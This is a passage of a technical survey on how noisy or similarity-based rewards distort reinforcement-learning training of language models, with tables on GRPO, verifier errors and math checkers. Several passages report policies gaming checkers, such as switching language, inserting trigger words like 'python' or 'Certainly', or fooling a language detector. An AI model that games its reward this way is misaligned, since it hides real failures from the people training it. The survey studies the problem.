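|---|---|---|---|---|
| "six" (reference) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
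| "18:00" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| "nine" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.03 |

The two correct forms share no characters, but they get almost the same reward because the same solutions lead to both. In a real example from Xiao and colleagues, the question is whether quantum physics is deterministic, and the reference answer is "No". The policy gave 16 answers in ten different forms, such as "Quantum physics is not deterministic", and all 16 received credit.

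CER also gives credit to near misses. The policy gave the answers 14, 13 and 94 to a counting problem whose correct answer is 14, and received rewards of 0.752, 0.313 and 0.00004. Xiao and colleagues present the 0.313 as credit for being numerically close, but under the formula, 13 scores well because solutions that could end in 13 could also end in 14. A wrong answer still gets over 40% of the reward for the right one, so CER reduces under-crediting but introduces some over-crediting.

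The table shows average accuracy on six benchmarks, four in mathematics and two with multiple-choice questions from many subjects.

| Reward | 4B, general training | 8B, general training | 4B, mathematics training | 8B, mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
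| Trained verifier model | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| CER | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
| Mean of CER and rules | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

CER beat exact match by 2.2 to 7.1 points. After general training, it beat the trained verifier by only 1.0 and 0.5 points, which could be partly chance. Combining CER with rules worked best in all four cases. With 16 solutions per question, training took 67.4 hours with CER and 45.2 hours with exact match.

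Xiao and colleagues also prove that CER, averaged over the policy's answers, equals the probability of writing the reference exactly. If the reference is "six", a policy that always writes "18:00" therefore earns no reward, even when that answer is correct. CER shares credit among forms that the policy already treats as interchangeable, but a policy that always writes the reference still earns the highest average reward.

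### Drift towards the reference

In the group of eight at the start of this section, the correct response that used the reference's wording had an advantage of +2.65, and the correct paraphrase had −0.38. If an update multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηA) with η = 0.1, a single update raises the probability of the reference's wording by about 35% relative to the paraphrase. Many such updates would make the paraphrase rare, and once the policy stops producing it, training can't reward it for being correct.

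No published study seems to have measured how the variety of correct answers changes when a cross-encoder or another text-similarity score is the reward. The closest measurement concerns the mean-probability reward from Yu and colleagues. In *DARL*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared that reward with their own version, which adds a small bonus for answers somewhat less probable than the reference. They had a language model reword reference answers, checked 2,000 of the results by hand, and tracked the probability the policy assigned to them during training. The reworded answers became more probable with the bonus than without it.

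Their other measure was entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more possible next tokens. Entropy fell rapidly under both rewards at first, then stayed higher with the bonus in the middle of training. Later it levelled off with the bonus but kept rising without it, so the reward without the bonus did not steadily narrow the policy. Higher entropy can also come from wrong or incoherent alternatives.

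The benchmark results are hard to interpret. With the bonus, a 7-billion-parameter policy scored 43.9% on English logic puzzles, compared with 31.9% for the earlier method. But Huang and colleagues' system scored 42.4% even with the bonus switched off, so most of that gain must have another cause. On a writing benchmark, the bonus accounts for the whole gain, from 67.5 to 70.9. A Llama model's writing score fell from 66.3 to 53.5 under the mean-probability reward, which is consistent with drift towards short reference answers. Under a rule-based reward it fell further, to 20.7, so reference wording can't be the only explanation.

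### Learning the favoured form

Under-crediting arguably solves itself, because the policy can learn to write in whatever form earns the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that answered in Chinese because the checker rejected English, and others that added a formatting command so that a mathematics checker would accept their answers.

The reply is largely right if the form is arbitrary. Nothing is lost if a policy learns to write "six" instead of "18:00", and the small benefit that Zhou and colleagues found from adding equivalent answers suggests that one form is often enough for short answers. But the policy must occasionally produce the favoured form before training can reinforce it. The form is also arbitrary only if users don't care about it, and someone who reads English would care about getting an answer in Chinese.

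The reply fails when the favoured form is a method. Suppose a policy is right 90% of the time when it looks for a notice on the pharmacy door and 60% of the time when it reasons from the day of the week, as the reference does. With the F1 scores from Anna's example, and zero for a wrong answer based on the notice, the notice method averages 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.36. The reference's method averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.67 = 0.87. Training would favour the less accurate method, even though every pair of steps is scored correctly. Adding one point for a correct final answer raises the averages to 1.26 for the notice method and 1.47 for the reference's. The more accurate method would score higher only if a correct final answer added more than about 1.7 points.

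## What the two errors do to training

When over-crediting and under-crediting occur in the same group, each makes the other worse. Suppose the reference is again "The pharmacy closes at six in the evening", and the policy writes the four responses below. The scores are invented.

| Response | Correct | Score | Advantage | Deserved advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy shuts at six in the evening. | yes | 0.98 | +0.73 | +1 |
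| The pharmacy closes at nine in the evening. | no | 0.95 | +0.53 | −1 |
| The pharmacy closes at five in the evening. | no | 0.94 | +0.47 | −1 |
| You can collect your prescription until 18:00. | yes | 0.60 | −1.72 | +1 |

The mean score is 0.8675 and the standard deviation is about 0.155. Training therefore reinforces two wrong answers and suppresses a right one, even though the scorer gave a right answer the highest score.

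The low score for the paraphrase distorts the advantages more than the high scores for the wrong answers do, because it pulls the mean below both wrong answers' scores. If the paraphrase also scored 0.98, the advantages would be +0.98, −0.70, −1.26 and +0.98, close to those from correct grading, even though the wrong answers would still score 0.95 and 0.94.

### The average push towards correct answers

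The earlier approximation for the effect of one update on the probability of a correct response was η · Cov(A, c), with c equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. Let p be the probability that the policy answers correctly, m1 the average score of its correct responses and m0 the average score of its wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation σ gives correct responses an average advantage that is (m1 − m0)/σ higher than that of wrong ones. For a variable that is either 0 or 1, the covariance is p(1 − p) times this difference. The change in p is therefore about

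η · p(1 − p) · (m1 − m0) / σ

Only m1 − m0 can be negative, so its sign determines whether accuracy rises or falls. In the pharmacy group, m1 is 0.79 and m0 is 0.945, so the difference is −0.155 and the policy becomes less accurate.

With yes-or-no rewards, m1 is the share of correct responses that the checker accepts, or 1 minus the false-negative rate, and m0 is the false-positive rate. The difference is then

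J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect checker, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. With a pass mark of 0.9, the checker would accept both wrong answers in the pharmacy group and one of the two right ones, which gives J = 1 − 1 − 0.5 = −0.5.

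*TRUER* (2026) describes a similar failure in a method that has no reference answer and treats the most common answer as correct. Of 32 responses, 18 share one wrong answer, 10 are right and four are wrong in other ways. The 18 receive a reward of 1 and the rest receive 0. The GRPO formula then gives each of the 18 an advantage of +0.88 and each right response −1.13, so training is likely to increase the wrong answer's majority.

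*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives the J/σ gap for GRPO and calculates that, if errors are random, accuracy rises towards 100% when J is positive, drifts when J is 0 and falls towards zero when J is negative. A smaller positive J only slows learning, so a checker with J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one.

### What the average hides

The same derivation works for any property of a response, including its wording. The three pharmacy responses that follow the reference's wording score 0.957 on average, and the paraphrase scores 0.60. The gap for wording is therefore +0.357, more than twice as large as the gap for correctness and in the opposite direction. Training pushes the policy towards the reference's wording whether or not this improves accuracy.

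This can happen even when m1 − m0 is positive. If "Pharmacies sell medicine" replaces the "five in the evening" response and scores 0.20, the average score of the wrong answers falls to 0.575, so m1 − m0 is now +0.215 and accuracy should rise. But "nine in the evening" still gets +0.85 and the correct paraphrase gets −0.26. m1 − m0 is positive only because the scorer gives a low score to an obviously irrelevant answer.

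The averages also depend on what the policy currently writes. "Pharmacies sell medicine" has the lowest score, so it will probably disappear first. If the other three responses were then equally common, m0 would be 0.95 and m1 − m0 would be −0.16. A scorer can therefore pass a test before training and still mislead the policy once training has removed the easy mistakes.

Responses would lose some variety even with a perfect checker. A response can contribute to an update only if the policy generates it, so common responses receive more reinforcement than rare ones with the same advantage. In the model that Rad and colleagues analyse, the correct approach that is most common at the start eventually displaces the other correct approaches. A similarity score changes which approach prevails, because it favours the one used in the reference.

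### Random errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the test verdicts at random, separately for each rollout. The model began at about 12.8% accuracy on validation problems. After two passes through the data it reached 20.8% with correct verdicts, 18.6% with J = 0.7 and 13.4% with J = 0. With J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%.

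At J = 0.3, they found that a checker that rejected 70% of correct programs and accepted no wrong ones led to 16.0%, while one that accepted 70% of wrong programs and rejected no correct ones led to 14.6%. The standard deviation may explain part of this difference, because when only 12.8% of responses are correct, accepting most of the wrong ones adds a lot of variance to the rewards. For a prompt with that accuracy, J/σ is about 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The difference is smaller in their groups of eight, because with only false negatives, about 73% of such groups would have no accepted responses.

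However, the theory also implies that false negatives should do more harm late in training. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/t² if there are no false negatives, but only 1/t if there are some, where t is training time. Rad and colleagues cite the experiment as support for these rates, but its results suggest the opposite. Their runs lasted 1,410 steps, which may be too few to reach the late phase.

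The structure of random errors matters as well as their frequency. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 374 short Python problems. In their main experiment they flipped the test results of a whole group at once, with probability q. Ignoring penalties for bad formatting, a flip reverses every advantage in the group, so the average advantage is

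(1 − q)A + q(−A) = (1 − 2q)A

At q = 0.2, the training signal keeps 60% of its strength and still points in the right direction. With flip rates up to 20%, the average unit-test score late in training stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 from clean training, and at 30% it was 2.0 points lower. These estimates are rough because the validation set has only 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

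Flipping individual rollouts did more harm than flipping whole groups. At a 10% flip rate, the best score was 0.864 with individual flips, 0.891 with whole-group flips and 0.900 with clean training, though the 0.864 comes from only two runs. A whole-group flip reverses the sign but still separates good responses from bad ones, whereas an individual flip puts a good response with the bad ones or a bad response with the good ones. A similarity scorer makes this second kind of mistake when it overrates one near-copy or underrates one paraphrase.

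Random errors can also lower the accuracy that a policy eventually reaches. Many systems add a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that with this penalty, training on noisy rewards settles at a lower accuracy than training on clean ones, however long it continues. Rad and colleagues' equations give the same result when they include the penalty. The size of the loss depends heavily on the penalty's weight. For a policy that starts at 20% accuracy and a checker that makes each error a quarter of the time, El Mansouri and colleagues' formula gives a final accuracy of about 41% with a weight of 1, compared with 68% for a perfect checker. With a weight of 0.04, both are practically 100%.

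All of these experiments draw new errors each time, so a response that is scored too low once may not be the next time. A cross-encoder, however, normally returns the same score whenever it is given the same two texts. If it underrates a paraphrase once, it will do so for the rest of training, and more data won't average the error away.

### Errors that depend on the response

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this more persistent kind of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They call an error systematic if it depends on the question and the response, for instance on whether the response contains a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid such an error.

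The experiment used sums such as "332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756", whose answers a program can check exactly. It trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO and a checker that had deliberate faults. Each run had 500 steps, with 64 questions per step and four rollouts per question. A correct checker measured the policy's real accuracy throughout but did not affect the reward. The table shows the final accuracy on 500 new questions.

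| Fault in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Rejects right answers that lack this marker | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
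| Accepts answers within 100% of the true value | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected a format, the policy stopped using it and then learned arithmetic almost as usual. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English caused only a delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo learned to produce repetitive English words that the language detector misclassified. But OLMo ended 13.5 points lower when the checker rejected half of its right answers at random, and it isn't clear that more training would have closed the whole gap.

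Systematic false positives did far more harm, and how much depended on what else the models learned along with the rewarded word. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and mostly continued with sound arithmetic. But models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and followed it with invented output, so the reward reinforced a whole way of answering that produced poor arithmetic.

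Egashira and colleagues measure this with a pattern's "conditional advantage", the average advantage that responses with the pattern would get from a perfect checker. They trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. At the start of training, "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and had a conditional advantage of −0.13. The model learned to repeat its instructions, and its accuracy fell to about 2%. "To the result" was about as common but had a conditional advantage of +0.27, and accuracy levelled off at 68%. "Let me verify" had a conditional advantage of −0.14 but appeared in only 5.9% of responses. It never became common, and accuracy reached 89%.

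The same measure could apply to a similarity scorer, with the reference's wording as the trigger. In the pharmacy group, three of four responses have that wording, and their deserved advantages average −0.33. The wording is therefore both common and associated with wrong answers, the combination that led to collapse in the arithmetic task. In a group where most near-copies are correct, the conditional advantage would be positive, and training would probably plateau at worst.

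The size of the undeserved reward also matters. When "python" triggered a false positive only 80% of the time, training was very slow but did not collapse completely. At 50%, the models no longer exploited the word, and accuracy rose almost normally. At that rate, a wrong response with the keyword received 0.5 on average, while a right response received 1. A moderate bonus for an irrelevant feature may therefore do little harm as long as right answers score clearly higher. The pharmacy scores don't meet this condition, since a wrong near-copy scores 0.95 and a right paraphrase 0.60.

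A cross-encoder makes both errors at once. Egashira and colleagues tested some combinations and found that the effects of single errors don't simply add up. Adding the format-based false negatives to the false positives changed little. Rejecting English while also accepting "Certainly" had opposite effects on the two models. Qwen switched to Chinese, which made it less likely to write "Certainly", and its training was only delayed, while OLMo collapsed completely.

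### Near answers and soft scores

Of these faults, accepting answers near the true value is the most similar to what a similarity score does, because the credit depends on how close the response is to the reference rather than on an unrelated keyword. Near misses are also easy to produce, because a model learning to add will get close before it gets the sum exactly right.

The sum above equals 79.637, so a 10% tolerance accepts anything between about 71.7 and 87.6. The models quickly learned to land in this range. By about step 50, the false-positive rate was nearly 1, and almost every rollout in every group earned the full reward. Learning stopped because rewards no longer differed within the groups. It did not reverse, because estimating a sum roughly does not make a model worse at computing it exactly. But when OLMo had 16 attempts at each question, the share it answered correctly at least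 once fell from 75.8% before training to 70.4% afterwards.

A smaller tolerance can do more damage. When the checker accepted near answers on only one side of the true value, it made fewer mistakes at the start than when it accepted them on both sides, but the final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to overestimate or underestimate. The damage also depends on the starting model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, collapsed at every tolerance except the smallest, 0.01%. Egashira and colleagues suspect that it could already produce near answers, so rewarding them taught it nothing useful.

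The comparison with soft scores does not hold at the point where learning stopped, because their checker gave exact and approximate answers the same reward of 1. A soft score can give exact answers slightly more, and in GRPO a small gap can have the same effect as a large one. A soft scorer that always ranked exact answers above near misses would not cause this plateau. But if it ranks near misses unreliably, the groups still produce full-size advantages, and the policy keeps changing but is trained on the scorer's mistakes. A text scorer also measures how similar two answers look as text, not how close they are in value, so it may give a high score to a number with two digits swapped even when that number is far from the true value.

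Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, have a theory that does cover graded rewards, for a simplified policy that learns from a single prompt with exact gradients. They show that a mediocre response can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time if it is much more common at the start than the best one. In their simplest case, the raw preference for a response (its logit) grows at a rate equal to

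probability of the response × (its reward − average reward)

Suppose a policy writes a near-copy with the wrong closing time 60% of the time (score 0.95), a correct answer 5% of the time (0.98) and something irrelevant 35% of the time (0.20). The average score is 0.689, so the near-copy's logit grows at 0.60 × (0.95 − 0.689) = 0.157 and the correct answer's at 0.05 × (0.98 − 0.689) = 0.015. At first, the correct answer becomes less probable, although it has the highest score. A scorer can therefore rank every response correctly and still delay the policy's improvement for a long time.

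Shang and colleagues found something similar when they used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to satisfy two formal constraints in each response. A graded reward gave 0.5 for each constraint satisfied, and an all-or-nothing reward gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. If the model started out much better at one constraint, it could learn only that one with the graded reward, but it learned both with the all-or-nothing reward. If the constraints were about equally hard, both rewards usually worked. In some cases the graded reward succeeded and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the experiment is not a general argument against partial credit.

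Under the same theory, some errors do no harm. If a wrong response scores below the policy's current average, it generally loses probability whether its score is 0.1 or 0.4. Ordinary ranking accuracy counts all misrankings equally, which may be one reason it is a poor predictor of improvement from training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. Ignoring the harmless errors usually better predicted which reward model would help most, but the correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4.

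The formula with m1 − m0 holds for any score because it describes only the arithmetic of a single small update. The predictions about whole training runs have narrower support. The theory based on J and all of the arithmetic experiments concern yes-or-no rewards, and Shang and colleagues cover graded rewards only in a simplified setting. The claim that an off-the-shelf cross-encoder would cause a plateau or a collapse is therefore an inference that no published controlled experiment has tested.

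### How the studies fit together

Gupta and Joshi surveyed 58 studies and found much the same pattern as in the arithmetic task. Random errors mostly slow learning. False positives that the policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. Systematic errors that the policy cannot trigger, such as a fixed set of wrong reference answers, gradually reduce accuracy or have a limited effect. A checker's error rate matters mainly when comparing errors of the same type.

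Whether reward errors have a consistent direction explains most of the apparent contradictions between studies. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. Zhu and Kang called noisy data destructive after replacing correct reference answers with the model's own wrong answers. This lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and 9.8 points when all of them were. These results can both be right, because the random flips had no consistent direction, while the wrong references rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. A similarity scorer's preference for certain wording is more like the wrong references.

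A model can also learn when many of the accepted answers are wrong. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, studied checks that can expose a mistake but cannot confirm that an answer is right. On a set of logic puzzles, 73% of the answers that passed were wrong. But the checks rejected 35% of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, so J was 0.35. Training a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO on these checks raised the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 16 attempts from 71.3% to 74.4%. When the model checked its own solutions to mathematics problems, it detected only 12.5% of the wrong ones, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 16 attempts rose by less than a percentage point.

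However, J does not fully explain the results of training. Gupta and Joshi report that training with language-model judges that were at most 81% accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. If right and wrong answers were equally common in the test of the judges, 81% accuracy would correspond to J = 0.62, and the theory of random errors predicts steady learning at that value. The policy probably got worse because the judges' errors weren't random.

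Plesner and colleagues' experiments with judges suggest the same. They had a language model predict which unit tests a program would pass and used its predictions as the reward. The best real score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. With the smaller judge, the real score then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own scores kept rising, as in the cases of reward hacking described earlier. Both judges recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one also accepted more wrong ones. However, there was only one run per judge, and the two differed in other ways too.

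Researchers still disagree about which error deserves more attention. Gupta and Joshi conclude that false positives do more harm at equal J, citing the comparison by Rad and colleagues. They also point out that practitioners get conflicting advice, citing Plesner and colleagues for putting precision (the share of accepted answers that are right) first and Rad and colleagues for maximizing J. But Plesner and colleagues now write that their experiments can't settle the question, because in their design swapping the two error rates leaves the advantages unchanged in groups without formatting penalties. False negatives also hurt training. In one comparison in the survey, correcting a rule-based checker's false negatives raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

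Some results don't fit the theory of random errors. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model collapsed when they flipped 30% of the rewards, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which completely random rewards (J = 0) raised a Qwen model's accuracy on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had seen the benchmark before, since it could complete 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Another is that the way GRPO limits the size of updates strengthened habits the model already had. The question remains open, and it affects much of the evidence on noisy rewards, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use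 a Qwen model.

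## Mathematics: small changes in text, large changes in truth

Mathematical notation makes both over-crediting and under-crediting likely. Adding one symbol can make a correct answer wrong, as when "x = 3" becomes "x = −3", and two equal answers can have no characters in common, like "1/2" and "0.5".

The table below gives eight pairs. The string score is 2M/T, the formula from *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, applied to single characters, ignoring spaces and with powers typed as "^2". The last column gives the error one would expect from a general-purpose cross-encoder, not a measured result.

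| Reference | Response | Exact verdict | String score | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 3 | x = −3 | different | 0.86 | over-crediting |
| (x − 1)(x + 2) | (x − 1)(x − 2) | different | 0.90 | over-crediting |
| [0, 1) | [0, 1] | different (only the second interval contains 1) | 0.80 | over-crediting |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | different as coordinates | 0.60 | over-crediting |
| {1, 2} | {2, 1} | equal as sets | 0.60 | under-crediting |
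| (x − 1)(x + 2) | x² + x − 2 | equal | 0.35 | under-crediting |
| 5% | 0.05 | equal | 0.33 | under-crediting |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | equal | 0.00 | under-crediting |

The wrong responses average 0.79 and the right ones 0.32. These pairs are hand-picked, so the gap doesn't show how often a policy would produce such answers. The two rows with swapped numbers have the same edit and the same score, but order matters for coordinates and not for sets. Scoring both rows correctly therefore depends on what the brackets mean. A cross-encoder may have learned some of these conventions, in which case it would do better than character matching.

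No cut-off on the number of edits can separate right answers from wrong ones. Every answer has wrong answers one symbol away, while an equal form can be many edits away (expanding (x + 1)^20 gives 21 terms). Equality is also transitive (if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C), but closeness is not. A chain of single-digit changes can turn any number into any other, so a checker that treated each small change as harmless would have to accept every number to be consistent.

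### Numbers in embeddings

*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether text embeddings (the vectors that bi-encoders compare) preserve numbers. The researchers used a language model to build 1,000 questions about finance, each with two answers that differ only in a number. If the question is "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. A model is right if the question's vector has a higher cosine similarity to the correct answer's vector than to the wrong answer's.

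Thirteen widely used models averaged an accuracy of 0.54, where guessing would give 0.5. Those built on large language models reached 0.56 and the smaller encoders 0.51. Average accuracy varied with the format of the numbers, from 0.62 for numbers such as 0.8, where the best model reached 0.74, to 0.50 for four-digit integers. Numbers with more significant digits were generally harder. The models did much better on questions that asked for a value above a threshold than below one, which is what a general preference for larger numbers would produce.

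Surrounding text seems to make a number harder to detect in a sentence's vector. Deng and colleagues inserted every whole number from 1 to 1,000 into one sentence about a shareholding and compared the vectors of neighbouring versions. Their similarities were close to 1, whereas bare numbers were easier to tell apart. Most models also did better when the question was shortened to something like "Which number is above 200?" A wrong number in a long algebraic step may therefore barely change the step's vector. A tiny difference would still be enough for GRPO if it usually had the right sign, but at an accuracy of 0.54 the sign is right only slightly more often than chance.

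The study covers embeddings, not cross-encoders. A cross-encoder can compare 15% with 20% directly, and cross-encoders did clearly better than bi-encoders on negation. The study's task also requires the model to apply an inequality, whereas a scorer comparing a final answer with a reference often only has to detect that two numbers differ.

### A reranker for mathematical definitions

*Ontology-Guided Neuro-Symbolic Inference* (Labre, 2026) applied an off-the-shelf cross-encoder to mathematics, but for search rather than as a reward. The system gives small language models definitions from OpenMath, a standard that describes the meaning of mathematical symbols for software. For each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, a keyword search and an embedding search selected 50 of 1,040 definitions. The cross-encoder, Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B, then scored each of the 50 for relevance to the problem.

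The reranker was meant to remove definitions from neighbouring fields. A problem about the greatest common divisor (gcd) of two integers can also retrieve the definition of the gcd of polynomials, which has the same name but applies to different objects. Labre gives no scores for this example, so it doesn't show how reliably the reranker separates the two.

The system kept only 1,543 of 25,000 pairs after reranking. The definitions had slightly hurt a 9-billion-parameter model, but they began to help it when the cut-off on the reranker's score was stricter. Labre still concludes that, even with reranking, the system struggled to connect problems in ordinary language with formal definitions. Only 24.2% of problems had any definition that scored 0.5 or more. In number theory, three of the five easiest problems did, and these are typically phrased like "What is gcd(48, 18)?" At the next level,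 where most are word problems, only one in ten did. Labre mostly blames gaps in OpenMath, but measures those gaps by the reranker's own score, so the figures would be the same if the reranker gave relevant definitions low scores.

This reranker could not check answers even if its relevance scores were better. The definition of the integer gcd is equally relevant to "gcd(48, 18) = 8" and "gcd(48, 18) = 6", but only the second is true.

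### How symbolic checkers compare answers

Like exact match, a symbolic checker extracts the final answer and converts it to a standard form, but where possible it then tests whether the answer is mathematically equivalent to the reference instead of comparing strings. It may compare numerical values within a tolerance, or subtract one expression from the other and simplify. For example, it accepts (x − 1)(x + 2) and x² + x − 2 as equivalent because their difference simplifies to 0, and rejects 3 and −3 because their difference is 6.

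Such checkers rarely accept a wrong answer, but they reject a fair number of right ones. Gupta and Joshi report figures from Huang, Zeng and colleagues' *From Accuracy to Robustness*, in which rule-based checkers for mathematics had a precision of at least 0.99 and an average recall between 0.86 and 0.93, so they rejected roughly 7% to 14% of correct answers. If half of all responses are right and recall is 0.9, a precision of 0.99 implies that the checker accepts about 0.9% of wrong answers, so J ≈ 0.9 − 0.009 ≈ 0.89. On general science questions, recall fell to between 0.35 and 0.58.

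Much of the loss comes from how checkers are configured. Xin's *Where the Verifier Fails*, again as Gupta and Joshi report it, tested four configurations of widely used checkers on rewrites mathematically identical to the reference, and they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on input it was meant to handle. These faults are fairly easy to repair. The same audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more, which is a small version of the near-answer fault that stopped learning in the arithmetic experiments.

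### Equations, sets and matrices

Symbolic checkers are less dependable when the answer is not a single number. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) introduces Principia, a benchmark and training set whose answers are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices or piecewise functions. In early tests, SymPy, the algebra library behind many checkers, failed to match "−4ni" with "−4in" because the symbols were in a different order and the reference used a special font command for i. It also failed to match two infinite products that differed only in the name of the index, n in one and m in the other. The reference for that problem began with the words "The generating function is", which made it even harder to parse.

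Human annotators settled 168 cases in which math-verify, a symbolic checker based on SymPy, disagreed with o3, a language model serving as a judge. They sided with o3 in 94.05% of cases and with math-verify in 5.95%. Because the sample excludes every answer on which the two checkers agreed, the 94.05% figure is not math-verify's general error rate.

In the same results, math-verify's published precision and recall imply that it wrongly rejected 70 of the 75 equivalent pairs and wrongly accepted 88 of the 93 others. Aggarwal and colleagues had sampled equal numbers of both kinds of disagreement, so one can't tell which error is more common in practice. But a symbolic checker's near-perfect precision on ordinary mathematics evidently doesn't extend to every kind of answer.

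They then used three checkers as the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose average score across several benchmarks was 13.3 before training.

| Checker used as the reward | Trained on mostly numerical answers | Trained on Principia |
|---|---|---|
| math-verify (symbolic) | 28.7 | 16.3 |
| general-verifier (a small trained verifier) | 29.9 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (a general language model) | 30.5 | 31.8 |

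The choice of checker hardly mattered when answers were mostly numerical, but it determined whether training worked when answers were complex. Although the small verifier had agreed with the annotators on 82.7% of the disputed cases, the policy trained with it performed worse than before training. GPT-OSS-120B had an advantage in this comparison because it had also generated Principia's training problems and reference answers. Each reference was the answer that at least five of the model's eight attempts agreed on.

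Even that step was difficult, because GPT-OSS-120B was inconsistent about which attempts agreed. It sometimes marked answer A as equal to B and B as equal to C, but not A as equal to C. Aggarwal and colleagues had to add a procedure to repair these contradictions. They did not test similarity scores, which aren't guaranteed to be transitive either.

### Two alignment rewards that worked

Against all this stand two systems that rewarded resemblance to a reference solution and improved at mathematics.

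*Supervised Reinforcement Learning* starts from about 1,000 difficult problems for which the language model DeepSeek R1 wrote solutions in numbered steps. Each step becomes a separate exercise. The prompt contains the problem and the solution's earlier steps, and the policy generates free-form reasoning before writing the next step. The string score applies only to that step, and a response in the wrong format gets −1.

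This raised the published average of a 7-billion-parameter model on four competition-level benchmarks from 24.6 to 27.6. However, the four individual scores published with that average have a mean of only 26.9, so the gain may be closer to 2.3 points than 3.0. Rewarding only the final answer gave an average of 24.5, and ordinary supervised training on the same solutions lowered it to below 17. On these hard problems, a crude measure of similarity did better than an exact check of the answer, probably because the model seldom found a right answer to reward.

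Experiments directly support the method's choices to compare single steps and to discard groups whose scores barely differ. Comparing whole solutions instead gave 25.9. Keeping the low-variation groups gave 24.7, practically no improvement over the untrained model. GRPO magnifies small differences, so these groups may have contributed mostly noise.

The design suggests other reasons, which the experiments don't test separately. Since the policy continues from correct steps, it has fewer valid ways to differ from the expert than if it wrote a whole solution. The prompt can also include the title of the next step, which narrows the choice further. The policy's private reasoning doesn't affect the score, so the policy can reach the step in any way. Under the paper's formula, the last step of a solution is never an exercise, so string matching probably seldom scores a final answer, where one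 wrong symbol matters most.

Li, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, took a different approach. Their method extracts the formulas and the assignments (such as "x = 5") from a teacher model's reasoning and from the policy's. It finds the longest sequence of items that occur in both in the same order, then calculates F1. The reward for a correctly formatted response is

R = correct + λ · F1

where "correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is the weight on alignment. The table shows the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions for which the method extracts pairs of verbs and nouns instead of formulas.

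| Reward | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 26.8% | 25.8% |
| Correct answer only (λ = 0) | 28.4% | 29.8% |
| λ = 0.25 | 29.4% | 30.3% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.6% | 31.8% |
| λ = 0.75 | 29.0% | 32.3% |
| λ = 1.0 | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Alignment without the correct-answer term | 25.4% | 26.8% |

On MATH, the best weight was 0.5, and the benefit disappeared entirely at 1.0. Training on alignment alone left the model slightly worse than before. The 2.2-point gain at the best weight represents only 11 of 500 problems, so the exact best weight is uncertain.

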